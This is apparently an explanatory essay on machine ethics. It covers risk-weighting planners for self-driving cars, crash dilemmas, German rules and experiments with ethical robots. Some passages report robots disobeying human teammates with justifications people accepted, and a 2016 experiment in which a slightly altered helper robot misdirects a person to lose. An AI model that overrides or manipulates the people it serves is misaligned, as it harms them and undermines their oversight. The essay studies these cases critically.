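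The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would do, rated from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. If a small car collides with a van three times its mass, the car's speed changes three times as much as the van's, so its passengers are likely to suffer more. The planner ignores age and gender.

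It then sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. This might keep the car behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. Among the remaining paths, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If every path is too risky, it considers risk alone. The risk cost is:

`J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R`

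The letters w stand for weights, and each J is a different moral consideration:

- *J_B* is the average risk to everyone involved, which a utilitarian would want to keep low.
- *J_E* is the average difference between people's risks, so a path costs more if it concentrates the danger on one person.
- *J_M* is the worst harm anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ. It comes from John Rawls's idea of giving priority to whoever is worst off.
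- *J_R* reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a driver who breaks a traffic rule.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the numbers. A car can pass between a cyclist and an oncoming van by keeping closer to one or the other. Both paths are below the maximum acceptable risk and take equally long, and nobody has broken a rule. The risks are in thousandths.

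| Path | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | Risk to van | Average risk | Average difference | Worst harm (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.5 |
| Closer to the van | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0.6 |

If only the average matters, the car passes closer to the cyclist. If the average difference counts equally, the cost is 6.0 for passing closer to the cyclist and 4.67 for moving towards the van, so the car moves towards the van. If the worst harm is also given equal weight, the choice depends on γ. When γ is 10, the costs become 6.98 and 10.71, and the car moves back towards the cyclist. When γ is 20, the worst harm hardly counts, and the car moves towards the van again. The three weights are equal in both cases, so anyone who checked only the weights would miss that γ determined who bore the danger.

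Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, using equal weights as an example. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more.

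The simulated crashes are weaker evidence. There were few to compare, and the two planners caused a similar amount of harm to other road users overall. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. The Technical University of Munich, where the planner was developed, reported that the team had tested it only in simulation but planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

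In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues object that the planner estimates every risk, including other people's, from the car's own point of view. Suppose a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car can predict the other vehicle's movements well, so it calculates a low risk. But the other driver didn't know the car was coming and may brake or swerve in surprise.

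Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore had their planner estimate how predictable its movements were to everyone else. In 683 simulated scenarios, a version that balanced its own risk against other people's faced 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than a selfish version, but reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A purely altruistic version did worst overall, because it endangered its own car without consistently making the others much safer. When merging, the balanced version pulled into a narrow gap if the other drivers could easily predict its path, and waited for a wider one if they couldn't. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are hardly any good models yet of what people expect a car to do, and the other vehicles again never reacted.

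### Do crash dilemmas happen?

A car faces a crash dilemma only in the unusual case where it can't stop, still has enough control to steer towards one victim rather than another, and can predict fairly accurately what will happen on each path. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall argued in 2020 that, with the information a car will actually have, braking in a straight line is always the least risky response. Turning uses some of the tyres' limited grip, which leaves less for braking. It may also make the car skid, and then the car can't control what it hits.

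At town speeds, a car can stop in about the same distance it needs to swerve around an obstacle. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its tyres can provide a total acceleration of 7 m/s². If it uses 5 m/s² to swerve, it has about 4.9 m/s² left for braking, because the two accelerations act at right angles. Moving two metres sideways and straightening up takes almost 1.3 seconds and 13.6 metres of road, and the car is still travelling at 28 km/h at the end. If it braked in a straight line instead, it would stop in 13.8 metres.

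At 100 km/h, however, the car needs 55 metres to stop but could use all its grip to move two metres sideways within about 30 metres, in ideal conditions, so swerving could save someone whom braking could not. Swerving would also put the car into the next lane or onto the verge at nearly full speed. Davnall may therefore still be right about the risk, but the stopping distances alone don't prove it.

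Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz and at Hamburg University of Technology, also thinks cars should brake by default. A car that leaves the road may roll over or hit something its sensors missed, and he doubts that software can estimate such dangers well enough to justify swerving. Regulation 157 allows an automated car to swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with anyone in its new path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. Under these conditions, a car may swerve into an empty lane but may not choose between two groups of pedestrians.

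Manufacturers might still feel pressure from public opinion to build cars that choose whom to save. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million answers to crash dilemmas, and people generally preferred to save the larger group, but they had no option to treat both sides equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later offered that option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent. A recent book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reports that 81.6 per cent still chose to save the greater number. When Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data, the figures appeared to be reversed, with 81.6 per cent choosing equal treatment. If he is right, one of the main arguments for letting cars decide by the number of victims loses much of its support.

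The car can also brake when its other options run out, which is nearly always acceptable. Scheutz's care robot had no such fallback. Braking can still cause harm, for instance if a lorry is following too closely. But slowing down reduces the harm to whoever the car hits, without the car needing to know who they are.

### Ordinary driving

In his 2018 paper *Never Mind the Trolley*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that the important moral choices arise in everyday situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. These situations happen constantly, and every car with the same software handles them the same way. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, an account of the Munich planner by IEAI, the institute that funded it, makes the same point about braking and keeping a distance, since both affect who is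 exposed to more risk.

Speed is the clearest case. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars five metres ahead, and the car brakes at once at 7 m/s². From 30 km/h, it stops just in time. From 50 km/h, it is still going 40 km/h when it hits her. Whoever decided how fast the car should pass parked cars had already made that difference, and no choice in the last second could make up for it.

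In January 2026, one of Waymo's driverless taxis hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before it hit her, and that her injuries were minor. The moral question was whether 27 km/h was slow enough outside a school at that time of day, not which of two people to hit. In December 2025, Waymo had recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. The law already required the taxis to stop, so they needed to recognise the situation and obey the rule, without weighing values.

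Driverless taxis may still be safer than human drivers. Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. This supports the view that careful design can prevent a lot of harm without moral reasoning in the car. But crash statistics don't show how the remaining risk was divided, or whether a cyclist felt safe when a taxi went past.

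In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) agree that classic dilemmas are rare in traffic and that smaller conflicts between values are common. A car can pass a cyclist at a legal distance and still intimidate her or soak her from a puddle. They propose that designers simulate such encounters, discuss them with the people affected and then build in an order of priority among the values for the conditions in which the car will drive. Outside those conditions, the car would hand control to someone else. This approach resembles value-sensitive design. It suits a disagreement about passing distance better than an emergency, when nobody has time to take over.

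*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) also calls for cars that do more than react ethically in rare emergencies. But its approach relies on reinforcement learning, so the car's designers would have to express the right treatment of cyclists as a reward before the car could learn it.

### Germany's rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in deciding what a car may do in a crash. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property, so a car may damage a fence to avoid hitting a person. But the commission concluded that nobody can standardise a true choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

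The commission banned distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or gender, and offsetting victims against one another, but it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These positions are consistent if the first concerns particular people in a crash and the second concerns risks to everybody before anyone knows who will be hurt. Driving more slowly in towns, for example, reduces injuries without anyone choosing a victim. The commission also ruled that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. Formosa and Ryan's car, which swerves towards the smaller group of pedestrians, would probably break this rule if that group had not helped create the risk.

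Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving turned part of this into requirements for manufacturers. As Hölzer summarises it, the car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what could be harmed and give human life the highest priority. If every path puts human lives at risk, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. These requirements leave open whether it may consider how many people are on each path. Current sensors can't always count people reliably, for example when one pedestrian stands behind another.

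### Whose decision is it?

A car that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an implicit ethical agent, like the cash machine. The Munich planner is harder to classify. It represents fairness and the position of the worst off, and weighs them for every path it considers, so by the Andersons' test it is arguably an explicit ethical agent. Its makers can't know which path it will choose at a particular junction, but they decide how much extra risk to a passenger is worth a given reduction in risk to a cyclist, and the car can't change that trade-off.

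Both descriptions are partly right, because the car chooses the path that best fits weights that people have set. The choice of weights matters more for accountability, since it applies to every car that runs the software. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final values to public agreement and suggest that countries or even individual users might choose differently. Individual choice is the more doubtful suggestion, because a passenger who chose a selfish setting would put other people at greater risk.

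*The Ethical Decision Head* proposes that cars learn from people's preferences instead of following a fixed formula. One version is based on minimising casualties and another on never using a person merely as a means. The decision still wouldn't be the car's own in any deeper sense, because people would choose whose preferences to collect and which moral theory to start from. The learned weights could also be harder to inspect than four terms in an equation.

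Some moral weights never appear in an ethics module. Geisslinger and colleagues decline to judge whether death is worse than a life-long injury, but they measure harm by the probability of an injury that is at least serious. That choice is also a moral judgement, because it counts death the same as a serious injury that heals.

Other weights come from the sensors. Hölzer notes that children are harder to detect because they are small, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h recognises adults from 20 metres away but children from only 12. It would stop in time for an adult but hit a child at about 18 km/h. Its code doesn't use age, and its planner could fully comply with the German ban on distinguishing between people. Engineers would find the problem only if they tested detection separately for children and adults. Hölzer thinks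 some of these differences can't be eliminated, and that policymakers must decide how much unequal treatment to allow.

Self-driving cars are a weaker case for giving machines moral judgement than their fame suggests. Most of what matters morally on the road depends on things a car can measure, such as speed, distance and mass, whereas a care robot may need to determine whether a patient has consented. The responsibility term in the Munich planner is an exception. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs from one who is running for his life, and that their software could not be expected to tell them apart. A car with better moral perception might detect that someone is chasing the second pedestrian. But the makers could also leave the term out, and the car would then give both pedestrians' safety the same weight without having to determine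 why either ran.

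## What must a robot be able to do to make moral decisions?

A self-driving car can treat a careless pedestrian and a fleeing one alike, because braking helps both. But a care robot has no single response that suits every patient who refuses a tablet. One patient may understand what the drug does and have decided against it, while another thinks the nurse is trying to poison her. To respond well to both, the robot needs several abilities, and it can fail at one while doing well at the rest.

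*When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) divides moral competence into five elements, based on what people do: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect (judging and feeling), moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. Malle and Scheutz expect people to treat a robot as a moral agent, and to blame it, if it seems to have norms, a vocabulary and at least one of the other three elements. Their earlier paper, *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), listed four elements because it treated moral vocabulary as part of the norm system.

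An engineer also needs to know the order in which a robot would use these abilities. Scheutz lists unsolved problems in roughly this order, starting with how a robot can detect a morally charged situation. The table combines his list with Malle's elements.

| Ability | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a situation is morally charged | Sensor readings, speech, records | Morally relevant facts, such as "the patient is in pain" |
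| Representing norms and values | Designers' rules, examples, people's corrections | The norms that apply to those facts |
| Settling conflicts between norms | The norms that apply and the actions available | An action that satisfies them all, or the finding that none does |
| Choosing when every option breaks a norm | The conflicting norms and how serious each breach would be | One action, and a record of the norm it breaks |
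| Explaining the choice | The facts, norms and options behind it | Reasons that a person can check and dispute |

### Where each ability can fail

Scheutz's robot detected its patient's pain from her facial expression. If a stroke had paralysed half of her face, the robot might have recorded that she was comfortable and done nothing, even if its moral reasoning was excellent.

A robot has to infer some morally relevant facts because it can't see them. Propping open the front door to carry in the shopping is harmless in most houses, but it endangers a resident with dementia who tends to wander off. Scheutz describes this as a particularly difficult problem for his group's software, which has to work out whether an action with an apparently innocent result would lead to a norm being violated.

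Once the robot has the facts, it needs norms to apply to them. Malle and Scheutz argue in *Learning How to Behave* that programmers cannot write down all human norms in advance, so robots will have to learn the norms of the place where they work. These norms depend on context and vary in strength. A carer should knock before entering a bedroom but not a kitchen, and failing to knock is much less serious than missing an insulin injection. A robot that gave both norms equal weight might delay the injection because nobody had answered the door. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) found no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, so engineers had nothing reliable to copy.

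The robot also needs a moral vocabulary to learn from correction. Suppose a patient tells it, "You shouldn't have told my daughter." She may mean that it should have kept the matter private, or that it should have told her son instead. A robot without the words to ask which she meant might learn the wrong norm.

When two norms seem to conflict, the robot should check whether some action would satisfy both, such as reaching a supervisor by another route. It may wrongly treat a conflict as real because it has considered too few options, or overlook one because the norms clash only several steps later.

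If every option breaks a norm, the robot must choose which to break, but the broken norm still matters. A robot that gives pain medication without approval because it can't reach its supervisor should tell the supervisor as soon as the connection returns. It will fail to do so if it has deleted the norm requiring approval from its calculation.

Finally, the robot has to explain itself. Malle and Scheutz include justifications, apologies and promises to do better in moral communication. Scheutz reports experiments in which robots disobeyed their human teammates to serve the team's goal, and people accepted this as long as the robot justified it. But people might also accept a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the robot's choice, so engineers should check whether the choice changes when they remove the fact that the robot cited.

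### Contesting a decision

People affected by a robot's moral decision may want to challenge it, not merely hear the reasons. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes five grounds on which they could do so. A patient's family might use them as follows against a robot that gave her a painkiller:

- *Ethical:* the robot broke a law or a duty, or caused too much harm.
- *Epistemological:* its facts were wrong or incomplete, perhaps because nobody had recorded an earlier dose, or its training data were biased.
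- *Explainable:* it cannot show why it gave her the drug.
- *Empirical:* its facts and principles were sound, but the decision worked out badly in practice.
- *Evaluative:* nobody could give it feedback, intervene or override it.

Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important, because she thinks human decisions must take precedence over the machine's. This does not settle whose decision counts if the patient wants the drug and her daughter wants to stop it.

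The challenger also considers how far the harm reaches, from one individual to family and friends, society or the whole world, and at what stage of development the problem arose. Aijaz combines the grounds, the reach and the stage in a formula, but the challenger chooses the values that go into it. The formula could help a regulator decide which complaints are most urgent, but it cannot show whether a complaint is justified.

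Aijaz accepts that most challenges will come after a product is in use, and that in health care there may be no time for a challenge. A machine may make millions of decisions about individuals before anyone notices a pattern that affects a community. She also assumes that even experts can hardly trace the decisions of artificial moral agents. That is true of many systems that learn, but a robot that stores its norms as explicit rules can show which ones it applied.

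### Acting for a moral reason

Reasons can also explain an action in a stronger sense, as what led someone to act. Misselhorn starts from a theory that goes back to David Hume, in which a reason for acting is a belief combined with a *pro-attitude*, an attitude that something ought to come about. Desires are the usual example. A woman goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has a copy. Neither the desire nor the belief alone would give her a reason to go. Some versions of the theory add an intention, since people have many desires they never act on.

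A moral reason has the same structure, but its pro-attitude is a moral one. For example, a nurse gives a patient a painkiller because she believes it will relieve his pain and thinks his pain ought to be relieved.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have beliefs. Daniel Dennett thinks we can attribute beliefs to a chess computer if that helps us predict its moves. Misselhorn finds this too easy, and it gives engineers little idea of what to build. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols, without understanding any of them. If a computer is in the same position, it has no real beliefs.

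Misselhorn replies that a machine could still have states with the same function as beliefs and desires, which she calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. They involve no conscious experience, and they are about something only because programmers and users give them meaning. She thinks they are enough to make a machine an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, but not to make it morally responsible. This leaves open whether they are enough for every decision we might give a robot.

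In a care robot, a quasi-belief that the patient is in pain would be a stored state that appears when there is evidence of pain and disappears when the evidence changes. Other parts of the program could use it to call a nurse, update the records or select a drug. The matching quasi-desire would be a state that, together with this quasi-belief, makes the robot look for ways to relieve the pain and stop once the pain has gone. A device that releases a tablet whenever it detects a grimace has neither. It would go on releasing tablets even if someone told it that the patient grimaces because of an old injury.

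### Principles, examples or both

Engineers can build in these states and abilities from the top down, by writing moral principles into the software, which then works out what to do in each case. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) describes a simple example by Emery Neufeld and colleagues, who added a rule-based supervisor to an agent that plays *Pac-Man*. In the "vegan" version, the supervisor blocks any move that would make Pac-Man eat a ghost.

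That rule is easy to apply because the program has an exact definition of a ghost. The main weakness of top-down systems is that abstract principles are hard to apply to particular cases. A robot instructed to respect a patient's wishes would still have to work out whether a mumbled "later" is a refusal. A utilitarian robot would also have to decide how far ahead to consider the consequences of its action, since they have no natural end. A robot that reasons about duties may need a logic in which no procedure is certain to reach an answer.

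Engineers can instead work from the bottom up and have the robot learn from examples. They might show it thousands of cases in which carers responded to a refusal, hoping it will pick up the judgement that experienced carers have but can't put into rules. The main weakness is that it is hard to tell what the robot has learned. If the carers gave way to patients who spoke clearly and pressed those who mumbled, the robot could learn that a refusal counts only when it is spoken clearly, and it would still score well on similar examples.

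Misselhorn would confine bottom-up systems to strictly controlled laboratories, because their behaviour is hard to predict and their decisions hard to reconstruct. This advice has become difficult to follow because the general-purpose models that now control many robots learn largely from examples.

A hybrid system starts with a framework of values and learns how to apply them in context. In MedEthEx, an early example, programmers supplied general duties and the system trained on experts' judgements. Misselhorn thinks hybrids are promising but at an early stage. Their characteristic failure is a mismatch between the framework and what the system learns. The robot may keep the right value but learn the wrong idea of what that value requires, as happened in some of Dargasz's tests.

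### The problem of relevance

All three approaches face the problem of working out which facts matter. Suppose a robot is about to give a man his usual heart tablet, and there is half a grapefruit on his breakfast tray. The grapefruit is irrelevant to almost every other decision the robot makes, but it could matter here because grapefruit raises the level of some heart drugs in the blood. The robot can't consider every object in the room before each action, but if it ignores everything that is usually irrelevant, it will miss the grapefruit.

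Philosophers call this the *frame problem*, after a narrower puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in the early years of artificial intelligence. If a programmer tells a robot only that moving a tray changes the tray's position, the robot cannot use classical logic to infer that the walls stay the same colour. Researchers have largely solved that narrower puzzle, but the wider problem remains because any new information might affect anything else the robot believes.

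Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons apply this to ethics. Since any new fact may matter morally, they conclude that nobody can capture the whole of morality in general principles without exceptions. Moral particularists agree that there are no such principles, and point out that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. A patient's enjoyment is normally a reason to let him carry on, but if he enjoys frightening the woman in the next bed, his enjoyment makes his behavior worse. On this view, a good moral judge needs to perceive what matters in each case, much as an experienced nurse notices that something is wrong before she can say what it is.

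Misselhorn replies that a robot doesn't need a complete system of morality. Horgan and Timmons themselves accept that principles can capture part of morality, and she thinks this is enough to make artificial moral agents possible. Her reply is convincing for a robot with a limited job, since people also manage with incomplete rules. But the robot may not recognize a case that its rules don't cover, because the fact that makes the case exceptional may not appear in them. Someone then has to correct the robot, and it has to be able to learn from the correction.

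### A robot that learns reasons

For a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz built an agent that works this way. Its design builds on one from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of *default rules*. A default rule supports a conclusion unless a stronger reason defeats it, so it can have exceptions that nobody listed beforehand.

The agent is a simulated delivery robot on a small grid. It has to carry a package from one shore to another across a narrow bridge. People also cross the bridge, and the robot may knock them into the water if it collides with them. Others fall in from the shore and will drown unless the robot pulls them out. Eventually it learns two default rules:

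`someone is on the bridge → do not push them off`

`someone is in the water → rescue them`

Dargasz treats these duties differently. The duty not to push is a constraint, which the robot can obey while it makes its delivery. A neural network estimates which moves would push someone, and a shield blocks them. The duty to rescue is a goal. When it applies, the robot stops delivering, and another network, trained by trial and error, steers it to the person as fast as possible. A shield alone could not ensure every rescue. If someone is stuck in the water but not drowning, the robot can always rescue them later, so waiting never leads to a state of failure that the shield could block.

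Suppose the robot is directly above a person on the bridge and someone else is drowning beyond that person. The robot can move left, right, up or down, stay where it is, or pull someone out. The rescue network selects "down", but the shield blocks only that move. No action satisfies both duties, so the robot records that they conflict.

It then looks for a set of rules that it can consistently accept. A rule is *triggered* if its fact is true. It is *conflicted* if the rules the robot has already accepted rule out its conclusion, and *defeated* if a triggered rule with a higher rank rules it out. For any set of accepted rules S:

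`Binding(S) = triggered rules that are neither conflicted nor defeated`

The robot can accept S only if S is the same as Binding(S). With two rules, there are four sets to check.

| Rules in S | Binding rules if neither has priority | Binding rules if rescue has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | Rescue |
| Do not push | Do not push | Neither |
| Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Both | Neither | Neither |

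If neither rule has priority, the robot can accept either one alone, and it picks one at random to avoid freezing. If the rescue rule has priority, the only set of rules that matches its own binding rules is the one containing the rescue rule, so the robot moves down.

The robot starts with no rules or priorities and learns them from a *moral judge*. When the robot neglects a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact that gave rise to it. The first time the robot ignores a drowning person, the judge returns "rescue" and "someone is in the water", and the robot adds the rule that if someone is in the water, it should rescue them. Later it may face the conflict on the bridge and choose at random not to push. The judge returns the same pair, and because the robot already has the rescue rule, it now ranks that rule above the one it was following.

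Dargasz eventually wants people to act as the judge, but in the tests the judge was a program that applied a fixed standard. This avoided a problem that human judges would probably cause, because they can disagree and the learning procedure adds priorities but never removes them. If one person taught the robot to put rescue first and another taught it the opposite, each rule would outrank the other. Both would be defeated, leaving the robot with no rules to follow. It would carry on with its delivery as if it had no duty to anyone. Further corrections would not help, because the procedure ranks a rule only above rules the robot was following, and it would be following none.

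### How it performed on the bridge

Dargasz ran 1,000 test deliveries, and the robot completed all of them. In 631 runs at least one person ended up in the water, and the robot rescued everyone. It detected a conflict between its duties in 44 runs, and in each of these it pushed someone off the bridge on its way to the rescue. It then usually pulled that person out first because they were nearest, not because it had pushed them in.

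For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent using a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which adds moral rewards to the reward for delivery and weights them so that moral behaviour always earns the most reward overall. This agent also completed every delivery. People fell into the water in 874 of its runs, and it rescued them all without pushing anyone. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people would fall in, and waited there. It therefore dealt with more emergencies than the reason-based robot, which had often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

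Dargasz argues that the second agent had learned the peculiarities of one simulation. A real robot would not know where the next person would fall or how long they could stay afloat, and a judge without that information could reasonably teach it to hurry. This is a fair objection to waiting at a known accident spot, but the 44 pushes were avoidable and result partly from how the robot represents its duty. It treats "rescue" as making the fastest possible move towards the person, so waiting for even one step counts as a breach. If the duty were to reach the person before they drown, and the robot could estimate how long that would take, waiting would often satisfy both norms.

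Dargasz then made the outcomes uncertain and started every run at the point of conflict. A collision had a 50 per cent chance of pushing someone into the water, and a person in the water had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step. The robot pushed someone into the water in 456 of 1,000 runs and arrived in time in 761. When the chance of drowning rose to 30 per cent, it pushed someone into the water in 450 runs but arrived in time in only 413.

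The robot hurried in both versions because its rules contain no probabilities. Waiting one step reduces the drowning person's chance of survival by 10 per cent in one version and by almost a third in the other. Someone could reasonably wait in the first and hurry in the second. Dargasz sees some advantage in the robot's consistency, since an agent trained on rewards might change its behaviour abruptly between 10 and 11 per cent, at a threshold nobody chose. But she accepts that a robot should in principle be able to take such probabilities into account.

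The ranking of duties is also too rigid in less serious cases. In another test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could have delivered its package on the way by taking a slightly longer route, but it took the shortest route to the person because any moral duty outranks the delivery.

The robot's rules carried over to new maps better than its skills did. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to one of the bridges, people fell into the water in 396 runs and the robot made only 99 rescues, because it kept heading for the old spot. Dargasz fixed this by retraining only the rescue network. The reward-trained agent did even worse after the same change, with 61 rescues in 791 runs, and needed new weights and complete retraining.

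Dargasz also moved a person from the left-hand bridge to the right-hand one. The robot pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict, because the network behind the shield had not learned that crossing the right-hand bridge could now push someone off.

These tests give little evidence of whether a robot could notice a moral situation for itself. The simulation signaled to the agent when someone was on the bridge or in the water, but a real robot would have to distinguish a drowning swimmer from one who was waving.

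Dargasz made the agent's reasons easy to inspect. A display shows the facts the agent has recognised, the duties it has derived from them and how it ranks those duties, so people can object to a missing rule or a bad ranking. But they would have found nothing wrong with the rule against pushing in those 438 cases. The fault was in the network that was supposed to enforce the rule, and the display doesn't show how that network reaches its estimates.

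## How well have robots built to make moral decisions performed?

Like most robots built to make moral decisions, Dargasz's delivery robot existed only in simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two groups that had put moral principles into physical robots, Alan Winfield's own group in Bristol and the Andersons in the United States. Both began with small problems. Winfield's robot tried to keep another robot from falling into a hole, and the Andersons' robot reminded people to take their medicine.

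### Winfield's robot and the hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot meant to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it. Before it acts, the robot uses a "consequence engine" to simulate itself and its surroundings. Every half second, it simulates ten seconds of each possible next move, predicts where everyone will end up, and scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second is enough to test 30 moves.

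Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole. In a simplified version with four moves, the robot would get these scores:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Only the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the person falls in |

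A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues added a rule that makes the robot choose the move that is least dangerous for the person. It chooses the move that is safest for itself only if she is equally safe whatever it does. Here it turns right, because a slow collision is less dangerous for her than a fall.

In the experiments, a second robot played the person. It could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. When there was one robot to save, the rescuer intercepted it in every run, but Winfield and colleagues do not state how many runs they made.

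They then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it usually had time to save one. Winfield explains the failures in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The rescuer would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, and keep changing course until it was too late to help either. This happened because it chose again twice a second without considering which rescue it had already begun. It saved both robots only by luck, when small differences in how the robots moved left just enough time for a second rescue.

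The group had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between the two. Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule, and he wanted to see what the robot would do in an evenly balanced dilemma.

Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky objected that a more capable robot would have solved this problem, but a more ethical one would not. Formosa and Ryan, who quote the objection, reply that no robot will ever be capable enough to save everyone in every situation, so robots will sometimes have to choose whose safety matters more.

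In the 14 failures, the rescuer needed to finish the rescue it had started, and its designers could have added that as a fixed rule. A faster robot might have saved both robots, but this one was already fast enough to save one. A theory about whose life matters more would not have helped, because the two robots were identical. If one of them had been a child, or had been carrying one, the choice between them would have been a moral one.

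Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, also argue that it was misleading to suggest that the robot made ethical decisions. They count a decision as ethical only if it is part of a process in which the agent develops ethical expertise, and Winfield's robot learned nothing from one run to the next. But this standard seems too strict, since it would exclude a robot that left the factory with excellent moral judgement and never changed.

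Winfield made fairly modest claims about the robot. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he classified it as an explicit ethical agent because it evaluates the consequences of each option and applies a rule to them. He also said it cannot justify its choices and called it an "ethical zombie". The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had told him that it could take into account only one kind of moral consideration, consequences.

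Overhead cameras tracked everyone's position for the robot, a laptop ran its simulations, and the engineers had programmed in the location of the hole. The experiment therefore tested whether the robot could choose well once it had the facts, not whether it could notice that somebody was in danger.

### How a small change made the robot harmful

Two years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that the same abilities could serve the opposite purpose. They had two humanoid robots play a version of the shell game. One robot played a person choosing between two buttons without knowing which one won. The other played an assistant who knew the winning button. The assistant predicted the player's choice from the direction the player was walking and, if the choice was wrong, waved its arms to point out the right button.

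Vanderelst and Winfield then made a small change to how the assistant valued outcomes. In one version, it ignored her and went to the winning button itself. In another, it pointed her to the losing button, although it gained nothing. The assistant had needed to predict what she would do and represent what she wanted in order to help her, and it used the same information to make her lose.

By 2018 Winfield had begun to doubt whether anyone should build ethical decision-making into robots that could kill people, such as driverless cars. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he worries about dishonest manufacturers, owners or technicians who choose bad settings, and above all hackers. Other robots can be hacked too, but Winfield thinks explicitly ethical robots are especially vulnerable because a few rules control so much of what they do. He concludes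 that solving these problems will take laws as well as engineering.

The experiment shows how easily someone could corrupt one small program whose decisions all depended on a single value. It doesn't show how often anyone would try, or whether a larger system would be as easy to corrupt. It still gives engineers a good reason to keep ordinary design constraints in a robot that also makes moral decisions, because corrupting the software can't make a weak motor stronger.

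### EthEl and the medication reminder

The Andersons' care robot, EthEl, has to decide when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to tell a nurse or doctor that the patient hasn't taken it. It weighs the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy, and none of them always comes first.

Each possible action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program learns how to weigh the duties from cases in which ethicists have said which of two actions is right. It subtracts one action's scores from the other's and searches for thresholds for these differences that reproduce the ethicists' answer in every case.

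The Andersons had first tried this in MedEthEx, their program for advising doctors on whether to accept or challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. With their scoring, this dilemma had 18 possible cases. They gave the program the answers to four, and it learned the principle that a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a serious loss of benefit. In the other 14 cases, this principle gave the answer that ethicists agreed on.

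EthEl applies the same kind of principle as time passes. A simplified version for reminders is:

`remind if (harm difference ≥ 1 or benefit difference ≥ 3) and autonomy difference ≥ −2`
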